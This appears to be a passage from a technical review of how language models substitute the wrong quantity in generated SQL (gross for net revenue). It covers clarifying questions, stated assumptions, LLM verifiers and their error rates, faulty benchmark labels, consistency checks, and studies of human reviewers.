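The most obvious drawback of asking is needless questions. On the yes-or-no sales tasks, a system asked about every open choice before running anything, and 79% of its questions had answers that could not have changed the result.

The user may also not know the answer. The manager can say whether she wants refunds subtracted, but perhaps not what a pending order was worth. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to prefer relevant questions that users can answer. On underspecified software tasks, the model matched GPT-5's success rate of 36.8% while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. The users were simulated here too, so the study doesn't show how often a real person would reply with a guess.

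Models rarely refused requests they could have fulfilled. Dasu and colleagues included 91 solvable tasks that differed only slightly from the impossible ones, and just one of the 1,547 responses to them was a wrongful refusal. But on eight of these tasks, MiniMax-M3, the model with the fewest false answers, used up its output limit on reasoning, which leaves the user without an answer just as a refusal would.

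Training models to be more cautious could also make them withhold right answers. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right on each of 100 requests, and it scores 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −3 for a wrong answer. Answering every request would score −20 on average, so the model should decline them all. This prevents about 30 wrong answers but withholds about 70 right ones. If a wrong answer lost only 1 point, answering would score +40 on average, so whether to decline depends on how much harm a wrong number does. A company might accept more wrong answers in a rough first look at its sales than in its published accounts. The decision to decline could also be based on a verifier's check of the finished code instead of the model's own confidence.

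### Answering and stating the assumption

A model can often avoid both refusing and delaying by stating the assumption behind its answer. If a manager asks for "revenue", the model could reply, "Gross revenue was 1,000. I did not subtract discounts or refunds." She can use the figure at once if that is what she meant, or ask for net revenue if it isn't.

An answer can be a failure even if it includes a warning. Of the false answers that Dasu and colleagues found, 19% included a warning that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible, but still provided code. The researchers count these as failures because the code is useless if the doubt is justified. The shop's gross total is different because it is correct for gross revenue even if the manager wanted something else, as long as the model doesn't label it net revenue.

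A model can state an assumption only if it detects that it made one. Two of the four models in the film-rental example didn't mention the choice. Fang and colleagues offer CONTRA as an add-on for Claude Code that lists the decisions a developer should confirm. The list could help with choices the model would otherwise make silently, but CONTRA's own results suggest it would be incomplete.

The user also has to see the note, and a finished dashboard may leave it out. Stating the assumption in the column heading, as in `gross_revenue`, is safer because the label is more likely to stay with the figure when someone copies it into a report.

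Asking is better when the next steps depend on the answer. If an agent is about to build ten charts from a revenue figure, a wrong assumption means redoing all ten, and a short question at the start takes much less time. For a single total that takes a second to recompute, the manager would probably rather have the number with a note stating the assumption. When a report runs overnight, nobody is there to answer, so the system has to state its assumption or leave the figure out.

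## Can the wrong quantity be caught after the code is written?

If the model has written the gross query without asking a question or stating an assumption, a person or a verifier can still catch the error before the manager uses the 1,000. A verifier is a procedure, usually itself built on a language model, that accepts or rejects generated code without seeing a correct answer. Verifiers make the accepted answers more reliable, but they also accept many wrong queries and reject many correct ones.

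### Three ways to check a query

Alrashed and colleagues built three verifiers on Gemini 2.5 Pro and tested them on queries for Spider, BIRD and a smaller benchmark, KaggleDBQA. Each would handle the shop's gross query differently.

In a direct critique, the model receives the request, the schema and the query, and judges whether the query is correct. It should detect that the query never uses the `discount` and `refund` columns, though the heading `net_revenue` may make it more likely to accept the query.

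Another verifier translates the query back into a question. The model is first given only the query and the schema, and might write "What is the total gross amount of all orders?" A second call compares this question with the manager's request and scores the match from 1 to 5, and the query passes if it scores at least 4. The heading is a bigger risk here, because a model that relied on it would write "What is the net revenue?", which would match the request perfectly. Replacing the heading with a neutral name before the translation would remove that clue.

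The last verifier runs the query on a small invented database. The model first makes up an answer, such as a net revenue of 450, and then data that fits it, such as one order of 500 with a discount of 50. A query for gross revenue returns 500 on this data, so the verifier rejects it. Like other self-written tests, this one can miss the error if the invented data has no discount or refund, or if the model repeats its misreading of the request.

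A verifier's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong queries it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of correct queries it rejects. The table gives both rates and applies them to 1,000 queries, 200 of which are wrong.

| Verifier | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Wrong queries accepted | Correct queries lost | Share of accepted queries that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
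| Direct critique | 0.775 | 0.062 | 155 | 50 | 17.1% |
| Translation back | 0.658 | 0.158 | 132 | 126 | 16.3% |
| Invented database | 0.595 | 0.169 | 119 | 135 | 15.2% |
| Translation and database must both accept | 0.402 | 0.305 | 80 | 244 | 12.6% |
| All three must accept | 0.364 | 0.326 | 73 | 261 | 11.9% |

Requiring the translation and the invented database to agree lets through 636 queries, about 80 of them wrong. This reduces the share of wrong answers from 20% to 12.6%. But it also rejects 244 correct queries along with 120 wrong ones, so about two out of three rejections are mistakes.

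Combining the two verifiers helps because their errors are nearly independent. If they were fully independent, both would accept a wrong query 39% of the time (0.658 × 0.595), and the measured rate is 40%. Their errors may be more closely related for substituted quantities, since both verifiers rely on the same model's interpretation of "net revenue". Running both takes more than 90 seconds per query, compared with eight for the direct critique alone.

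Alrashed and colleagues read ten of the wrong queries that the pair had accepted. A common pattern was a query with the right filters and joins but the wrong output columns. One query, for example, checked lap times but left them out of the result. The shop's gross query also fits this pattern, because it reads the right table and rows and is wrong only in what it returns. However, ten queries are too few to estimate a rate, and the pattern includes missing or extra columns, which a user would often notice.

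### Withholding the answer

A system can decline to answer whenever the verifier rejects its query. The generator that Alrashed and colleagues tested answered every question and was right 73.0% of the time. When its query had to pass both the translation check and the invented-database check, it answered 61.8% of the questions and was right on 82.1% of those. Out of 1,000 questions, wrong answers would fall from 270 to 111 and right answers from 730 to 507.

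Whether this is worthwhile depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If that is again *c* points, against 1 for a right answer and 0 for none, the two systems score:

without the verifiers: 730 − 270*c*

with the verifiers: 507 − 111*c*

The verifiers are worth using when *c* is above about 1.4. The direct critique rejects far fewer queries, so it is worth using when *c* is above about 0.8.

After a rejection, the system can also ask the user a question, as TiCoder does, instead of giving no answer. It could use the invented database to ask the manager, "For an order of 500 with a discount of 50, this query returns 500. Is that the figure you want?"

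### When the answer key is wrong

These rates depend on the benchmarks' reference queries. When the verifier rejects a faulty reference query, the rejection counts as an error. To find out how often this happened, Alrashed and colleagues hand-checked 90 of the 1,067 reference queries that the invented-database verifier had rejected.

In half of the sample, the verifier had rejected the reference query but accepted the generated one, and 43 of those 45 reference queries were wrong or belonged to an ambiguous question. In the other half, it had rejected both queries, and 20 of the 45 reference queries had one of these problems. Scaling up these results suggests that about 674 of the 1,067 were faulty, though the 99% confidence interval runs from 359 to 910.

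One of the faulty references is itself a substitution. The question is how many cities there are in Orange County, Virginia, but the query counts rows instead of distinct cities. The two numbers happen to be equal for Orange County, but for Loudoun County the same query would return 36 instead of 16.

After adjusting for such faults, Alrashed and colleagues estimate that the invented-database verifier rejects 4.2% of correct queries, rather than 16.9%, and accepts 41.2% of wrong ones, rather than 59.5%. At these rates, it would accept 849 of the 1,000 queries in the earlier example, of which 82 (9.7%) would be wrong, and it would reject 34 correct queries. These results can't be compared with the pair's, because the pair's rates haven't been adjusted in the same way.

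The audit covered only reference queries that this verifier had rejected, so it can't show how many of the others are faulty. It also doesn't support the abstract's claim that more than two-thirds of "generator failures" come from flawed labels. Of the 90 references sampled, 63 were faulty, but the researchers drew the sample from the rejected references, not from the generator's failures. Jin and colleagues didn't limit their check of BIRD to rejected references, and they found faults in about half of the questions.

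### Why another benchmark gives better results

In *NL2SQL-BUGs*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) gave six models the similar task of judging directly whether a query matches its question. Their benchmark has 2,018 queries for BIRD questions, 999 of them wrong.

They built it because databases report so few of these errors. They found that 658 of the 667 errors (98.7%) made on BIRD by CodeS, a model trained to write SQL, were semantic. This is far above the 30.9% that Shen, Wan and colleagues found, mainly because "semantic" here covers any valid SQL query that doesn't match the question, even if its only fault is an extra column.

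The benchmark sorts errors into nine groups and 31 types, mostly by which part of the query is wrong, such as the columns, the tables or the conditions. The shop's gross query would probably count as "attribute missing", because it leaves out two columns. If the table already had a `net_amount` column, the same query would be an "attribute mismatch".

On average, the models judged 75.16% of the queries correctly. The table compares the results for three of the models, converted to the Google study's terms, with that study's results for direct critique on BIRD.

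| Verifier | Wrong queries accepted | Correct queries rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Google's direct critique (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 74.7% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.7% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.7% | 31.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.8% | 33.3% |

GPT-4o and Claude caught far more wrong queries than Google's critique did, partly because they were stricter overall and also rejected nearly a third of the correct ones. Strictness can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.0 Flash, though the older model, rejected about as many correct queries as Google's critique and accepted less than half as many wrong ones.

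The wrong queries that Liu, Shen and colleagues collected were probably easier to recognize than those of Alrashed and colleagues. They came from CodeS and two other systems, one of them built on an earlier generation of pre-trained model. Alrashed and colleagues used a more advanced generator because they wanted plausible queries with subtle faults.

The labels differed as well. Liu, Shen and colleagues first had two PhD students check BIRD's reference queries, and removed the faulty and ambiguous cases. The Google study kept the original labels, so some of the queries its critique accepted were correct but labelled wrong. For the invented-database verifier, adjusting for bad labels lowered the false acceptance rate by 18 percentage points. A similar adjustment would explain only part of the 42-point gap between Google's critique and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The prompts also differed, and only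 a test of both methods on the same queries could separate these causes.

#### Knowing what is wrong

The models in *NL2SQL-BUGs* also had to name the type of error. They named attribute mismatches, where the query uses the wrong column, in only 19% to 33% of the queries that had one. They named a missing condition in 36% to 71% of cases when the question stated the condition, but in only 0% to 14% when the question implied it.

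These figures may include queries that a model rejected for the wrong reason, so they are not detection rates. The reason matters if the model then has to repair the query. A model that rejects the gross sales query for lacking a date filter may add the filter and still sum gross sales.

### Newer models as judges

More recent tests show that strictness varies with the model and the database. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) measured how often models wrongly flagged correct SQL. Across four Spider databases, Claude Opus did so in at most 2% of cases. On one of those databases, GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 11.4% to 22.7% when it received a more detailed schema, while GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 9.1% to 6.8%.

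On a financial database from BIRD, GPT-5.4-mini wrongly flagged 17.0% of the correct queries. It often flagged queries for not proving that a value, such as a particular year, existed in the data. More schema detail resolved seven of these false alarms, but 11 remained. A company would therefore have to test a verifier on its own data before relying on it.

Such a measurement needs trustworthy labels. *TraceSQL* (2026) ran two verifiers on all 1,534 reference queries in BIRD's development set, and they accepted only 60% and 63%. If every reference query were correct, each verifier would be wrongly rejecting more than a third of them. Many are faulty, so some of the rejections were presumably right, but the acceptance rates alone can't show how many.

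How much the judge can see also matters. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on answers about perovskite solar cells. When the strongest judge saw only the question and the answer, it accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from SQL queries, but only 6% to 11% of those from systems that search through text. Seeing the query and its output lowered the figure for SQL answers to 26.0%, and seeing the correct answer lowered it to 0.8%.

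In ordinary use, a reviewer has no correct answer to compare with the result, but the query is available to inspect. A reviewer who sees only "Net revenue: 1,000" has almost nothing to check, so a system should always include the query with the number.

### When several queries agree

Another way to check a query is to have the model write several and see whether they return the same result. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, put this idea on a mathematical footing. They define two quantities for a given task:

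- the *error* is the probability that a generated program gives the wrong output on a randomly chosen input;
- the *incoherence* is the probability that two independently generated programs give different outputs on such an input.

If two programs disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. The chance of that is no more than the chance that the first is wrong plus the chance that the second is wrong, so:

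incoherence ≤ 2 × error

Suppose the model writes the gross query 60% of the time and the net query 40% of the time, and every test database contains a refund. Two queries will disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. From this, we can calculate that the error is at least 0.24 without knowing the right answer. The actual error is 0.6, so the bound is correct but far too low.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on HumanEval and MBPP. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and the researchers ran them on 1,000 generated inputs. A model's programs disagreed on 66% of the HumanEval tasks where it made errors and on 69% of such tasks in MBPP.

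They say the method produces no false positives. This is true of the task as a whole, since any disagreement between programs proves that the model sometimes gets the task wrong. But the disagreement doesn't show which program is wrong, so a user whose own program is correct may still receive a warning. The proof also assumes that each task has a single correct answer. If the manager asks only for "revenue", a gross query and a net query can return different figures and both be acceptable. The disagreement is then a reason to ask her which she means.

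Generating more programs per task, and more varied ones, catches more errors. For GPT-4o on MBPP, the detection rate was 40% with two programs per task, 72% with ten and 81% with 50. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, which makes the model's output more varied, increased the rate from 54% to 81%. Adding test inputs made much less difference.

#### Agreement on the wrong answer

When the programs always agreed, the average error fell, but only from 30% to 19% on MBPP and from 11% to 5% on HumanEval. The model makes the remaining errors consistently. Substitutions are likely to be among them, because a misleading column name or a familiar formula affects every sample in the same way.

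The problem is worse if the system takes a majority vote. The table shows the outcomes for five queries, each either gross or net.

| Chance that each query is gross | Majority picks gross | The five queries disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 91% |
| 60% | 68% | 91% |
| 80% | 94% | 67% |
| 95% | 99.9% | 23% |

At 60%, the majority vote results in gross 68% of the time, which is worse than using a single query. Adding queries makes this worse, reaching about 85% with 25 queries, because voting amplifies whichever reading is already more common in the model's output. Disagreement between the queries is more useful as a warning, since it appears in 91% of cases at 60%, but it disappears as the model makes the same mistake more consistently.

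A signal from inside the model might help when all the samples agree. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, a master's thesis (Klassert, 2026), trained small classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether its code was correct. In the best setting, a classifier would rank a correct program above an incorrect one about 90% of the time. The predictions were less reliable for real software projects, and the method needs access to the model's internals. It is also unclear whether the method would detect a substitution, since the model may show no more uncertainty than it does for a correct query.

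### What people check and what they miss

People checking the code can bring knowledge that the model lacks. The closest study of how they do this is *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* by Gu and colleagues (2023). The researchers watched 22 employees of a software company, all with data analysis experience, review work by OpenAI's Code Interpreter. The participants could see the code, a plain-language explanation, and the data at each step. They also had a fuller description of the goal than the AI had received. Together they made 52 checks, 39 of them on an analysis with an error.

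In 41 of the 52 checks, they began by reading the explanation or the code to see what the AI had done. Many turned to the data only after something looked wrong. Some then filtered the tables themselves or repeated part of the calculation.

Three of the tasks contained clear substitutions. In one, the AI counted the units returned to a seller instead of the number of different products. In another, it looked for the cheapest single flight at each time of day instead of the lowest average price. In the third, it calculated percentages of the wrong total. According to the published record of each check, participants noticed a problem in 7 of 15 checks on these tasks, compared with 21 of 24 on the other flawed tasks.

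This comparison is rough because the groups are small, two participants ran out of time, and those who noticed a problem didn't necessarily find the right one. The tasks also don't divide cleanly, since the code for one of the other tasks counted booking records instead of flights. Four of the five people who checked that code noticed something, but it also applied its filters in the wrong order, which gave them a second fault to find.

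The AI's explanation of its code can mislead a reviewer. One participant used the explanation and the code to work out what the number of returned items should be, then accepted the answer because it matched. But the expected number came from the same misreading as the answer. A manager who reads "net revenue is the sum of `gross_amount`" and then adds up that column by hand would make the same mistake.

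People who know SQL can still miss errors in a generated query. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, gave 12 BIRD questions to 20 people who could write SQL. Half used a commercial tool built on GPT-4o, which let them read and edit the generated query, and the other half wrote their own. Those with the tool were faster but got 46% of the answers right, compared with 64% for those without it. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and it shrank to 14 points when one session in which the tool kept timing out was excluded. Most of the wrong answers came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible table. In both groups, positive remarks made while working were not a reliable sign that the answer was right.

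### Do plain-language explanations help?

Many managers can't read the query and depend on a description of it. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) tested this with marketing and sales professionals who had no professional programming experience. Ten of them read descriptions of eight AI-written analyses. The researchers had corrected the descriptions by hand where they didn't match the code. They also warned participants that the AI often made mistakes and offered a bonus for finding the most.

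Participants found no flaw consistently, and all of them missed some serious ones. They were better at spotting a visibly wrong step than a missing one. This suggests that the shop's error would be hard to catch, because it consists entirely of two missing subtractions.

In a second survey with 18 people, Virk and Liu divided the descriptions into numbered steps. For half of the tasks each person saw, they also listed two alternatives to each step. One analysis should have tested prices from \$800 to \$1,200 but tested only \$1,000. Five of ten people had noticed this in the original description. Eight of nine noticed it with numbered steps alone, but only four of nine did when the alternatives were included. On four other tasks, people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws. The groups were too small to show when alternatives help, but clear steps seem useful for catching simple errors.

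Studies of explanations for SQL also have conflicting results. Ipeirotis and Zheng describe an experiment by Ning and colleagues in which step-by-step explanations, diagrams and a dialogue with the system were no better overall than letting people edit the query directly. In a later study of 30 people, SQLucid users completed 85% of their tasks correctly, compared with 56% and 67% for users of two earlier systems. SQLucid links each part of its explanation to the query and the data, and lets users edit the explanation. One of the earlier systems also explained queries step by step, so an explanation alone doesn't account for SQLucid's better result.

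The content of the explanation probably matters more than its format. The manager can see what is missing if the explanation reads "This query adds up `gross_amount` and does not use `discount` or `refund`", but not if it reads "This query calculates net revenue", which only repeats the heading. A program could produce the more detailed explanation directly from the query and the schema, so it wouldn't depend on the model's description of what it had calculated.

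### Comparing the result with a known total

Accountants often check a figure by reconciling it with another source. If the manager knows that the shop kept 800 after refunds, she can tell without reading the query that a reported net revenue of 1,000 or 930 is wrong.

None of these studies tested whether giving people a known total helps them catch errors. The closest evidence comes from Gu and colleagues' study, in which some analysts made similar checks without being told to. One thought 2,800 flights to a city in one day was too many and looked into the calculation. Others added up rows by hand. Gu and colleagues consider such quick checks effective, but they did not compare people who used them with people who didn't.

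A check of this kind can also give false confidence. One analyst wanted to see whether the percentages for different languages added up to 100. They did, because the AI had calculated percentages within each genre, but the goal required percentages within each language. The record shows no sign that the analyst noticed. Likewise, if the manager compares the gross total with the shop's invoices, which also come to 1,000, the match will reassure her even though both figures are gross. She needs to compare the result with a known total for the quantity she asked for.

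Comparing the result with a correct total can still miss an error in how the amounts are divided, as with the refund counted in the wrong month and the food-delivery company's dashboard of withheld payments. The comparison therefore has to be as detailed as the decision requires. To choose between North and South, the manager would need a reliable net figure for each region, and if she already had those, she might not have needed the query.
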